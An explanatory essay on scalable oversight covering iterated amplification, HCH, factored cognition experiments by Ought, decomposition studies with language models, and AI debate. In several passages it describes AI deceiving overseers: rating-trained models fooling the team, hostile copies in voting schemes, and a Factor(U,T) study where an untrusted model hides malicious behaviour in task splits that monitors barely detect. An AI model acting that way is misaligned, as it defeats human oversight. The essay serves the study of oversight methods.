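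H could fix this by giving each assistant more to read, but a long message has more room for something that confuses or manipulates its reader. Christiano's proposed defence against such inputs was to have each copy see very little at a time. If the pieces become small enough, the people handling them need a manual that tells them how to split each kind of question. Safety then depends less on the common sense of the people in the tree and more on whether the manual's authors foresaw what could go wrong, which removes much of the original reason for putting a person in the system.

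Yudkowsky also argued that, without an outside score like the result of a Go game, amplification can't take H further than H would get by thinking indefinitely. Christiano agreed but didn't consider it a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky could believe that of a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, but not of people below average intelligence who each live for a day.

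So whether HCH would be good depends largely on an empirical question about people, and neither of them had the evidence to answer it in 2018.

### Does imitation copy the aims or only the behaviour?

Even if HCH would be good, training could produce something else, and most of Yudkowsky's remaining objections were about this. He thought imitation was the most interesting idea in the proposal. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has only that person's properties, whereas a system trained to pass a test may have other properties that the test doesn't measure. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

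Imitation is inexact in practice, and the protection it gives depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was reliably just a little less intelligent than him would be unlikely to hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, but a copy that merely passes for a person in conversation could have any property that people can't detect.

Close imitation is also difficult. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. To imitate someone through a whole day of thinking, a learning algorithm would need all the abilities that person shows in a day, in addition to its own. Yudkowsky concluded that the method would have to begin with a very powerful AI that nobody had yet aligned. That undermines the first premise, because even if the person being imitated is trustworthy, the system imitating them may not be.

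Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped that X's errors would make it clumsy but not malicious, and he proposed two safeguards. In the first, informed oversight, the amplified team examines how X reached its answer as well as the answer itself, perhaps using a second network that shares part of X's network and produces explanations. The second was a set of techniques for finding or ruling out the situations in which X would behave worst. Both require the team to be more capable than X, so they depend on the earlier rounds having gone well. Christiano said that a proof that either safeguard was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

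In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors and testing them wherever they disagreed, to weed out any that would mislead once they had the chance. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the method a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost rule the method out, because developers would choose faster, less safe ones. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors and was looking for other approaches.

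Overall, Yudkowsky thought the method couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence. He still urged people to fund Christiano's work. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but replied that most would apply to any other approach too.

According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a strong model's performance by training an initially weaker model on its outputs. The post considers using this to remove misalignment. If a strong model has bad aims that rarely show in its answers, a new model trained on those answers might learn the skill without the aims. The same possibility threatens amplification, because good aims could also be lost in imitation, and the third premise needs them to survive. In both cases the result depends on how much of a system's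 aims its outputs reveal, and on what the new model already tends to do in situations the examples don't cover.

The problem gets worse when the team supplies a reward, as Christiano and colleagues expected it would for many important uses. An X trained to get high ratings has a direct incentive to fool the team, which an X that only copies answers lacks, so the argument depends much more heavily on the team detecting its deception. Even if HCH were as wise as Christiano hoped, an X trained to please something like HCH might turn out quite different from it.

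### How small errors add up

Even people who mean well make mistakes, and a tree contains a lot of people. Suppose H splits a question into four parts, each assistant splits its part into four, and their assistants do so once more. That makes 64 small questions. If each answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the errors are independent, and the final answer needs all 64 to be right, the chance of success is

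$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer helps enormously. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three tries are wrong in the same way, and at worst that happens with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance that all 64 are right then rises to about 98 per cent, but this takes three times as much computation and assumes that the three tries fail independently. Three copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to get the same questions wrong. The table keeps each copy's error rate at 1 per cent and varies how many of those errors all three copies share.

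| Share of errors common to all three copies | Chance that all 64 majority answers are right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One in ten | 92% |
| Half | 72% |
| All | 53% |

Engineers met the same problem when they ran separately written programs side by side as a safeguard. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than usual to fail on it too. The practice still helped in industry, but engineers couldn't multiply the programs' failure rates to get the chance that all of them would fail at once. Copies of a single model are even less likely to differ in where they fail.

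Mistakes also compound from one round to the next. If X goes badly wrong 1 per cent of the time and the team relies on ten of its answers, the team goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time. A new X that learns to match the team will go wrong just as often, so the next team, relying on ten of its answers, will go wrong about 63 per cent of the time.

Christiano had anticipated this in 2016 and called the remedy reliability amplification. He was concerned more with the small chance that a copy isn't trying to help at all than with wrong sums. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile, two or more are hostile only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Exactly one is hostile about 3 per cent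 of the time, and then the scheme helps only if the two good copies can recognise good proposals, or each other, better than chance.

Voting is harder here than in arithmetic because many questions have more than one good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on which good answer to choose, the bad one may keep its 1 per cent share however many copies vote. On a long task, the group can also come to depend on a single copy. Three copies might each have a sound plan for a transit system, one based on trams, one on buses and one on an underground line. Once the group takes the first step of the tram plan, it depends on the copy that devised that plan, unless the others understand the plan well enough to carry on.

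The copies also need to be about equally capable. A superintelligent hostile copy would probably outmanoeuvre two honest ones of human ability. An input that reliably misleads one copy will also mislead all three (the last row of the table). Christiano planned to deal with such inputs separately, by making them harder to find. He thought amplification was a plausible strategy if reliability amplification worked, but that cascading failures could well be fatal to it otherwise.

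### Keeping approval and dropping amplification

The idea of an approval-directed agent could hold up even if the tree fails. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) rejects amplification but tries to rescue this part of Christiano's programme. Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like a human brain, objects to amplification mainly because he doesn't think systems built this way would ever be powerful enough to matter much in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. A reader replied that this doubt might also rule out things AI has already done, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. The example doesn't settle the matter, because mathematics has a kind of outside check that amplification lacks.

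Byrnes starts from a comparison that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent built to maximise the output of a scoring program may edit the program to give higher scores. Its designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with the current program, which gives no special credit for tampering. Demski called this the easy problem. In the hard problem, the score comes from a person, whom the agent may deceive or manipulate. Approval-directed agents apply the same remedy and judge every plan by what the person thinks now.

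Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that such a mind is possible. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and takes pride in being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. The trick might well work, but when Alex considers it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes the plan unattractive before Alex acts. Byrnes traces this feeling to an innate reward in the brain that he calls "Approval Reward". The example shows that this mechanism can exist in an intelligent agent, though other motives can outweigh it.

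Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either of two remaining problems. First, an AI may consider billions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may come to differ from the real person. Second, the stand-in is limited to what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing a new technology and considers a step that no person has the concepts to understand, the imagined overseer can't judge whether to approve it. Amplification was Christiano's answer to this second problem, and Byrnes has yet to find another. When a reader asked in the comments what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined drifted away from what was actually good, Byrnes answered that the post contained no plan for aligning AI and that he was still looking for one.

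## Can hard questions really be broken into easy ones?

Christiano hoped that experiments would settle whether people can do hard thinking in pieces. The factored cognition hypothesis is that a group can accomplish complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are self-contained, understandable and easier than the original. A cognitive task here is one that produces information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or the summary of a story.

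The demanding requirement is that subtasks be self-contained, which means that someone should be able to do one without knowing what it is for. If the original task is a hard physics problem, a worker should be able to do their share without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. Most teams don't work like this, because everyone in them knows what the team is trying to do.

Some tasks, including the permutation puzzle, clearly do split this way. But for amplification to work, the important questions that no single person can judge must also split well, and so must every subquestion that comes up along the way. They must split well enough that a team of copies of a model keeps outperforming a single copy.

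A single failed experiment can't refute the hypothesis, since the workers may have split the task badly or the tree may have been too small. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if one person could answer an important kind of question in a month but short-lived workers couldn't, no matter how many there were or how much they practised. It would also count against the hypothesis if the number of workers needed grew so fast with difficulty that developers would always choose another method. Success on a puzzle with a known method of splitting is weak support, because much of the work in answering a real question is finding how to split it.

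### Ten minutes each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, did the most to test the hypothesis on people. From September to November 2018 it ran a programming relay, an idea from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a computer program. One of the easier ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so it was clear when a team had succeeded.

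The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked on them for 48 hours in total and solved four. They took about 290 turns, an average of seven per problem, though some problems received far more than others. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind, and the average problem in the relay received 72 minutes.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one player had set the first digit of a number incorrectly in the code and no later player could find the mistake in ten minutes. On other problems, the notes slowed players down. One player described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. One problem needed a fast way to test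 whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The hypothesis calls for subtasks like this, but players couldn't always find one. To find a bug, for instance, they often had to understand both the problem and the program.

Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person working alone. It cautioned that it had not run a careful comparison and that players might have developed better strategies with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition, since the choice of problems, the teams and the software could each have caused the poor results. The relay was also an imperfect test of splitting problems, because players worked in a line and each could read the full problem, whereas in a tree of subquestions a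 worker sees only one piece.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

Ought then built software for trees, but in March 2019 it stopped asking people to produce answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that breaking down any interesting task took an extremely large tree of work, much of it unnecessary if an expert or a trained model could already answer the question. A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, so people might do better to split up the checking. Ought also changed course because a model that can't imitate people perfectly will make mistakes, and developers need a way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. They can do that with a procedure for judging answers, but not with a set of examples to copy.

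Ought ran the new experiments as a game. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other gave a plausible but false one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and whenever the experts answered a question differently, a new judge had to decide between their answers in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review, so every chain of questions could end in a quotation that a judge could trust.

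After some months, Ought had not shown that the game reliably led judges to the honest answer. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found were specific to the game's rules or to music reviews. Even careful people made avoidable mistakes, so several people would have to do each piece of work and vote on the result. The trees were also still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and produced no answer to the original question. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and concede the rest, which made the game similar to debate.

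### Forty-nine arguments about films

In the last published experiment, which was simpler, Ought (2020) tested whether judges could tell true claims about a film review from false ones when each judge saw only one step of the argument. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built the best case for that claim from a few smaller claims, each with quotations to support it. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges then saw only the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Other judges saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that claim was.

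The system accepted the main claim only if every step looked sound. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected a total of 2,722 judgements. For comparison, Ought also had judges assess the main claim with no evidence, and with quotations but no smaller claims in between.

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
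| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so the judges learned something from the arguments. They rarely accepted a false claim, which mattered most to Ought, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that splitting the argument into steps helped.

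These are also the most favourable figures, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. To handle this, the setting behind the last row relies almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step, and rejects a claim if that judge puts a step's chances below 23 per cent. When Ought used the median judgement with a threshold of 75 per cent instead, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments with only a few steps.

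The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which the critic meant as a comment on immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear (one of the group was a college graduate), but no short quotation did. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, the trouble was that

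$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The claim looked likely to anyone who saw only the quotation, but very unlikely to anyone who had read the review. The evidence against it was spread over about 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert had room for only 200. The same limit made true claims harder to support, because a review can show over two paragraphs that a film is experimental without containing a single sentence that proves it.

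Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the main claim was that a critic was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the critic was excited to see it spread, but not that the critic was excited about its politics. The critic actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because no quotation could show that evidence was absent. In one analysis of nine false claims that judges accepted, they had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

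Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually work for whole collections of books. This is difficult if one weak step is enough to reject a claim, because judges who are right about each step 90 per cent of the time would almost always reject a true claim with a hundred steps. Larger trees therefore need much more reliable judgements at each step, which Ought expected to get by making the steps simpler and the instructions clearer.

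Ought acknowledged the study's weaknesses. Its staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a tree of this size. Some judges in the two-level condition also saw more text than those who judged quotations alone. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in debates about amplification, later commented under Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that no follow-up had appeared.

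### Wentworth's case from ordinary work

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that we can already answer this question by looking at companies and government offices, which split up thinking every day and, in his view, do it badly. He presented the argument as a one-sided rant, harsher than his considered opinion, but it is the best-known attack on the hypothesis.

Wentworth sees HCH as an enormous bureaucracy. Its defenders reply that, unlike real officials, its members would all be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most real officials are also decent people trying to help, and their organisations still perform poorly because it is hard to coordinate people and pass knowledge between specialists. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows how to write one, will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is an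 expert in contract law. Similarly, a product designer working with a programmer will usually produce a worse product than a designer who can program. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but have found no general solution.

In a large tree, persuasive but false messages might also reach the top. Suppose a worker far down ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping, the next worker passes it up whether or not it is true. In a big enough tree, many workers will send such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people are most inclined to repeat, even if everybody means well.

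Wentworth accepts that some problems can be split. Assembly lines and markets for standard products both rely on good ways of dividing work. But he argues that amplification must split nearly every subproblem that comes up, so a single important one that nobody can split may be enough to make it fail.

An engineer in the same discussion explained why design work is hard to divide. A team of ten can build a better device than any one member could, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about lasers won't think of it. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project. Another sceptic compared factored cognition to a meeting where people present a report and leave, so somebody who tried an idea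 last week and saw it fail can't speak up when a colleague suggests it again.

Wei Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, thought the comparison with companies was unfair, because economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms to conflicting interests among the people in them, and copies of one person share the same interests. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people, most of whom wanted the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. A reader gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe. They stopped only when they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the others a set price for it. The price saved time by showing how much each activity mattered to one person and how much its risk mattered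 to the rest, which nobody had known before despite their shared aims.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reason to expect machines to do better. Every person in a group has to learn the rules it works by, but developers who use one model for every role need to teach it only once, so they can use far more elaborate rules. Wentworth accepted this point but said that anyone relying on it should put it at the centre of the proposal and test it. Shah also had doubts about the relay. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 person-hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, if a relay could solve it at all. He thought thirty-minute turns would have given players a much better chance.

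A tree can also succeed while wasting most of its workers' effort. With two subquestions per worker, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, so almost all of them could duplicate each other's work. Shah granted that the approximation would probably be poor. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody had given a reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

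Wentworth said that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, and Shah thought the same about copies of himself. Amplification needs only a modest gain in each round, so this settles the argument in its favour for the early rounds, but not for the later ones. In the simple model where everyone consults two copies, X imitates 1,023 people after ten rounds, and the eleventh round helps only if 2,047 people do better than 1,023. Shah agreed that the case for amplification needs a gain of this kind at every size. Wentworth's evidence from large organisations bears directly on the later rounds, which Ought's experiments were far too small to test.

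### What models gain from answering in pieces

With language models, researchers can test splitting without using people in every role or training a new model on the results, although OpenAI's work on summarising books did include training. The first attempts were weak. In 2019 Ought taught GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split questions such as the number of cells in an adult frog of a certain species. A person would find the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. The model's steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time. A system built from GPT-2 and Google correctly answered about 30 per cent of a set of factual questions that require several searches.

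By 2023 models were good enough for Ought to use them on scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described a way to build programs from many small calls to a model. When a program gave a wrong answer, a researcher looked through the record for the call that had failed, then split it further or gave it more context. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent at answering questions about papers on language processing. The researchers had to repeat this work for each kind of question, so the gains reflect their skill at splitting questions as well as the model's ability to answer them.

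How much splitting helps depends on the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. In the simplest, the model reasoned step by step in a single reply. In the most elaborate, it first planned a set of subtasks and the dependencies between them, then carried them out in separate calls. The single reply did better on school mathematics, scoring 93 per cent against 91. The planning method did better, by 64 per cent to 51, on a writing task that required the model to work the answers to ten trivia questions into one story, but it used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

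On harder mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues also used models of different sizes to plan the subtasks and to carry them out. Using a larger model to carry out the subtasks raised accuracy much more than using a larger model to plan them. In these tests, then, how well the subtasks were done mattered more than how well the problem was split. This may not hold for questions like the choice between transit designs, where the plan itself determines what counts as a good answer.

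Tests of newer models give another reason to break work into pieces. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (October 2026), Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues combined several questions in one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three. The questions were unrelated, so the model needed no new skill beyond answering them all together. On a set of hard science questions, every model's accuracy fell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten questions, and smaller open models lost more.

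The models had plenty of room left for text. They simply thought less about each question. If T(1) is the number of tokens a model spends on a question by itself and T(k) the number it spends when k questions share the prompt, Li and colleagues found that approximately

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

where the typical value of m was −0.54. With ten questions, each gets about 29 per cent of its usual thinking. Easy questions can spare it, because models tend to overthink them, and the tests that needed little reasoning showed no such decline. Questions that normally take long reasoning are the ones that fail. These fragile questions stay much the same for one model from prompt to prompt but differ between models, so a developer can find them by testing and give them more room. Grouping questions by fragility in this way saved tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

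Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found a similar decline when models solved several unrelated competition problems in a row and were scored only on the last. Open models of all sizes tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, while the leading commercial models held up better with four problems in a row. Golikov and colleagues blame the earlier reasoning, which stays in the context and draws the model's attention away from the current problem, whereas Li and colleagues blame a tendency to ration reasoning. The two explanations could both be right, and both suggest giving a hard subquestion a fresh context.

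Agents that delegate to copies of themselves break hard questions into easier ones. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) presents one called DOLORES. Given a task, it writes a short program that can run ordinary code, ask a language model a simple question, or call DOLORES again on a smaller task. For example, to find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" hosted the most matches that went to a deciding set, it would ask a model which city that is, start a new call to list the courts, and use code to count the matches. Each new call can split its own task again. The structure closely resembles HCH, with a model in place of the person, though people provide sample decompositions for the model to follow.

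DOLORES beat the best rival method of organising the same models by 24.8 per cent on average, over four tests that required long searches or long chains of reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat all the rival systems that used a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in more than half of the comparisons. The rivals tended to put too much work into a single model call, which then produced false information or stopped early. This is good evidence that models can find useful ways to split tasks of this sort. However, the rival systems also split their tasks in some way, so the comparison only favours small pieces over larger ones. All four tests also have answers that researchers can look up, so the results don't show whether the method works on questions whose answers nobody knows.

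### When splitting lets a person check the answer

A method can score better without giving answers that a person can check. Someone who reads a record of DOLORES at work may still be unable to judge the replies at the bottom of it. Splitting helps with oversight only if the person can judge the pieces, the final answer really depends on them, and the split leaves out nothing important. With Ought's false claim about the Chinese ban, only the third condition failed, but that was enough to stop splitting from helping.

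*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out. A model can decide on an answer for one reason and write out another. The researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then looked at whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the reasoning had probably not produced it. Answers depended much more on the written reasoning when the model handled each subquestion in a separate context than when it reasoned in one continuous passage. A misleading hint in the original question can't affect the answer to a subquestion if the model is shown only that subquestion. Using separate contexts was better for checking the model's reasoning but somewhat less accurate, because the model couldn't use its work on one subquestion to correct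 mistakes in another.

The model that does the splitting may itself be untrustworthy. In *Factor(U,T)*, Lue Chee Lip, Channg and colleagues (2025) studied a strong model that might be trying to slip harmful behaviour into a program. It splits the programming task, and weaker models that the developers trust write the code for each piece. Although the subtasks were small and described in easily readable English, monitors that saw only these instructions did little better than chance at telling malicious splits from honest ones, whereas monitors that read the finished code did very well. Monitoring worked better when the trusted model split the task, as in Sandoval and Rushing's *Factor(T,U)* (2025), and the monitor inspected the strong model's solutions to the pieces.

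An AI can also answer some of the pieces and leave the rest to a person. One method in Shi and colleagues' study of how people catch a model's errors worked this way. Google's Gemini divided a safety-related question into subtasks and answered each one several times. Where its answers agreed, it filled in the result as a suggestion that the rater could edit, and it left the uncertain subtasks to the rater. Panels of three raters were right 64.5 per cent of the time with this help and 62.5 per cent without it.

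The method raised accuracy slightly overall but lowered it where it mattered most, on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself. The panels' accuracy on those questions was 21.8 per cent with the method and 36.2 per cent without it. On questions Gemini got right, it was 11.5 points higher with the method. In both cases, raters had moved towards the model's view. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so most people were reviewing its answers instead of giving their own. The comparison doesn't establish cause, but it suggests a basic difficulty with asking people to judge only the parts a model is unsure of, because they never see the model's confident errors as open questions.

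People may be more useful when the smaller questions are about what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions, such as how a page should display recipes, and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also say they don't know or don't care, and each reply changes the questions that follow. When GPT-5 wrote the final specifications, they met 67 per cent of the requirements the user was supposed to have in mind, compared with 50 per cent after an ordinary conversation.

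With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 62 per cent, only two points more than a coding tool that asked no questions. Most of the "users" were a language model that had read the target specification and played a non-expert. Zhou and colleagues also saw improvement with human users, but giving a simulated user the specification in advance removes one of the main difficulties of writing one, which is working out what you want. The approach also leaves the user to find out later whether the finished website meets the specification.

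In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the judging by field of expertise. A medical question might have four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. No doctor knows enough to choose among all four, but a cardiologist can say with confidence that the illness isn't a heart condition. Yin and colleagues pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis from that specialist's field is correct. The answer is usually no, which rules out one option.

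That is enough to estimate how often a model is right. A correct answer never matches an option that a specialist has ruled out. A wrong answer matches it one time in three, since there are three wrong options and the choice of specialist was random. So if the model picks a ruled-out option on 10 per cent of these questions, it must be wrong on about 30 per cent of them. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

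$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

In the example, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The sample must be larger, because at that accuracy it takes nearly four "no" replies to give as precise an estimate as one full answer.

Yin and colleagues also used these estimates as a score for improving AI agents automatically, so the method can be used for training as well as testing. However, it measures accuracy over many questions and usually can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also requires a list of possible answers, prepared in advance, that includes the correct one. Each answer must fall in a field where some specialist can reliably reject it if it is wrong. Nobody has such a list for the choice between two transit systems, where the drawbacks may only appear when someone considers several specialties together.

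## How does debate reduce a large dispute to one small question?

In amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions. Debate gives that job to two AI systems with opposite interests, which search a large question for the one point most worth showing to a person. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and the two methods have much in common.

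### The rules of the game

The 2018 game has two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the answers and the statements and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

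The judge follows a written instruction, for example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself as AlphaZero did. This keeps them about equally strong, because a much stronger debater might win with lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. To save human time, a reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates.

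The debates are only for training. Once the model has learned to give answers it can defend, users can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a model trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because lying loses debates. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could be true for some judges and subjects and false for others. Neither Alice nor Bob has to lie in the full game. Unlike a lawyer, who must argue for the client, each chooses what to argue for, and ideally both choose the truth.

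In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained why lying in a debate might be hard. He described a debate between two people who knew quantum computing, held in front of a judge who didn't, about whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A liar who misstates a definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. A liar who says that quantum computers can solve all these problems has to name the algorithm and, since nobody knows of one, has to make it up. The opponent can then keep asking for details until the made-up algorithm fails at a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

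### Alaska or Bali

The paper's main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, perfect players don't need to say anything more. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob will name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The judge only has to compare the two places named, rather than go through a list of the world's destinations.

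In practice the judge may overlook something. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It shouldn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

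Alice and Bob leave out almost everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If a debater has ten sensible things to say at each turn, six turns allow a million different debates. The full case for Bali includes a reply to everything Alice might have said, so it is spread across this whole tree of arguments, but the judge sees only one path through it.

One path can be enough because Alice attacked what she thought was the weakest point in Bob's case, the passport. If Bob can answer her best attack, he could have answered the other nine, so the judge can skip them. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game, even without being able to judge any single move.

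The inference fails if Alice missed her best attack. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, pointed out on AXRP that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the other debater played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered.

To keep a debate on one path, the judge has to enforce two unusual rules. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but if Alice had to answer everything, the debate would spread out over the tree again. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this second rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still side with Bob.

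This format works badly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. The case for Bali might combine weather records, prices and other travellers' reports, none of them decisive, and Alice could attack the weakest. The paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if a debater has overstated that confidence. The researchers wanted to see experiments before trusting this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

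Some questions have no good answer, or none that fits into a short debate. Alice may then argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Judges should reward a justified admission of ignorance, but debate becomes useless if a debater can always win by saying that nobody can know.

### What a simple judge can settle

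Irving and colleagues support their hopes for debate with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast but limited computer program, J. It runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000 steps, while a method whose work doubles with every extra symbol would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish.

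The problems that J can decide alone form the class P. One of them is whether a given number is prime. Three mathematicians published a polynomial-time test for this in 2004 (*Computational Complexity Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The class NP contains problems where J can check a "yes" answer if someone else supplies evidence, called a witness. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if Alice names 300 people, J can confirm her answer by looking up 44,850 pairs. Mathematicians haven't proved that finding such answers is harder than checking them, which is the question of whether P equals NP.

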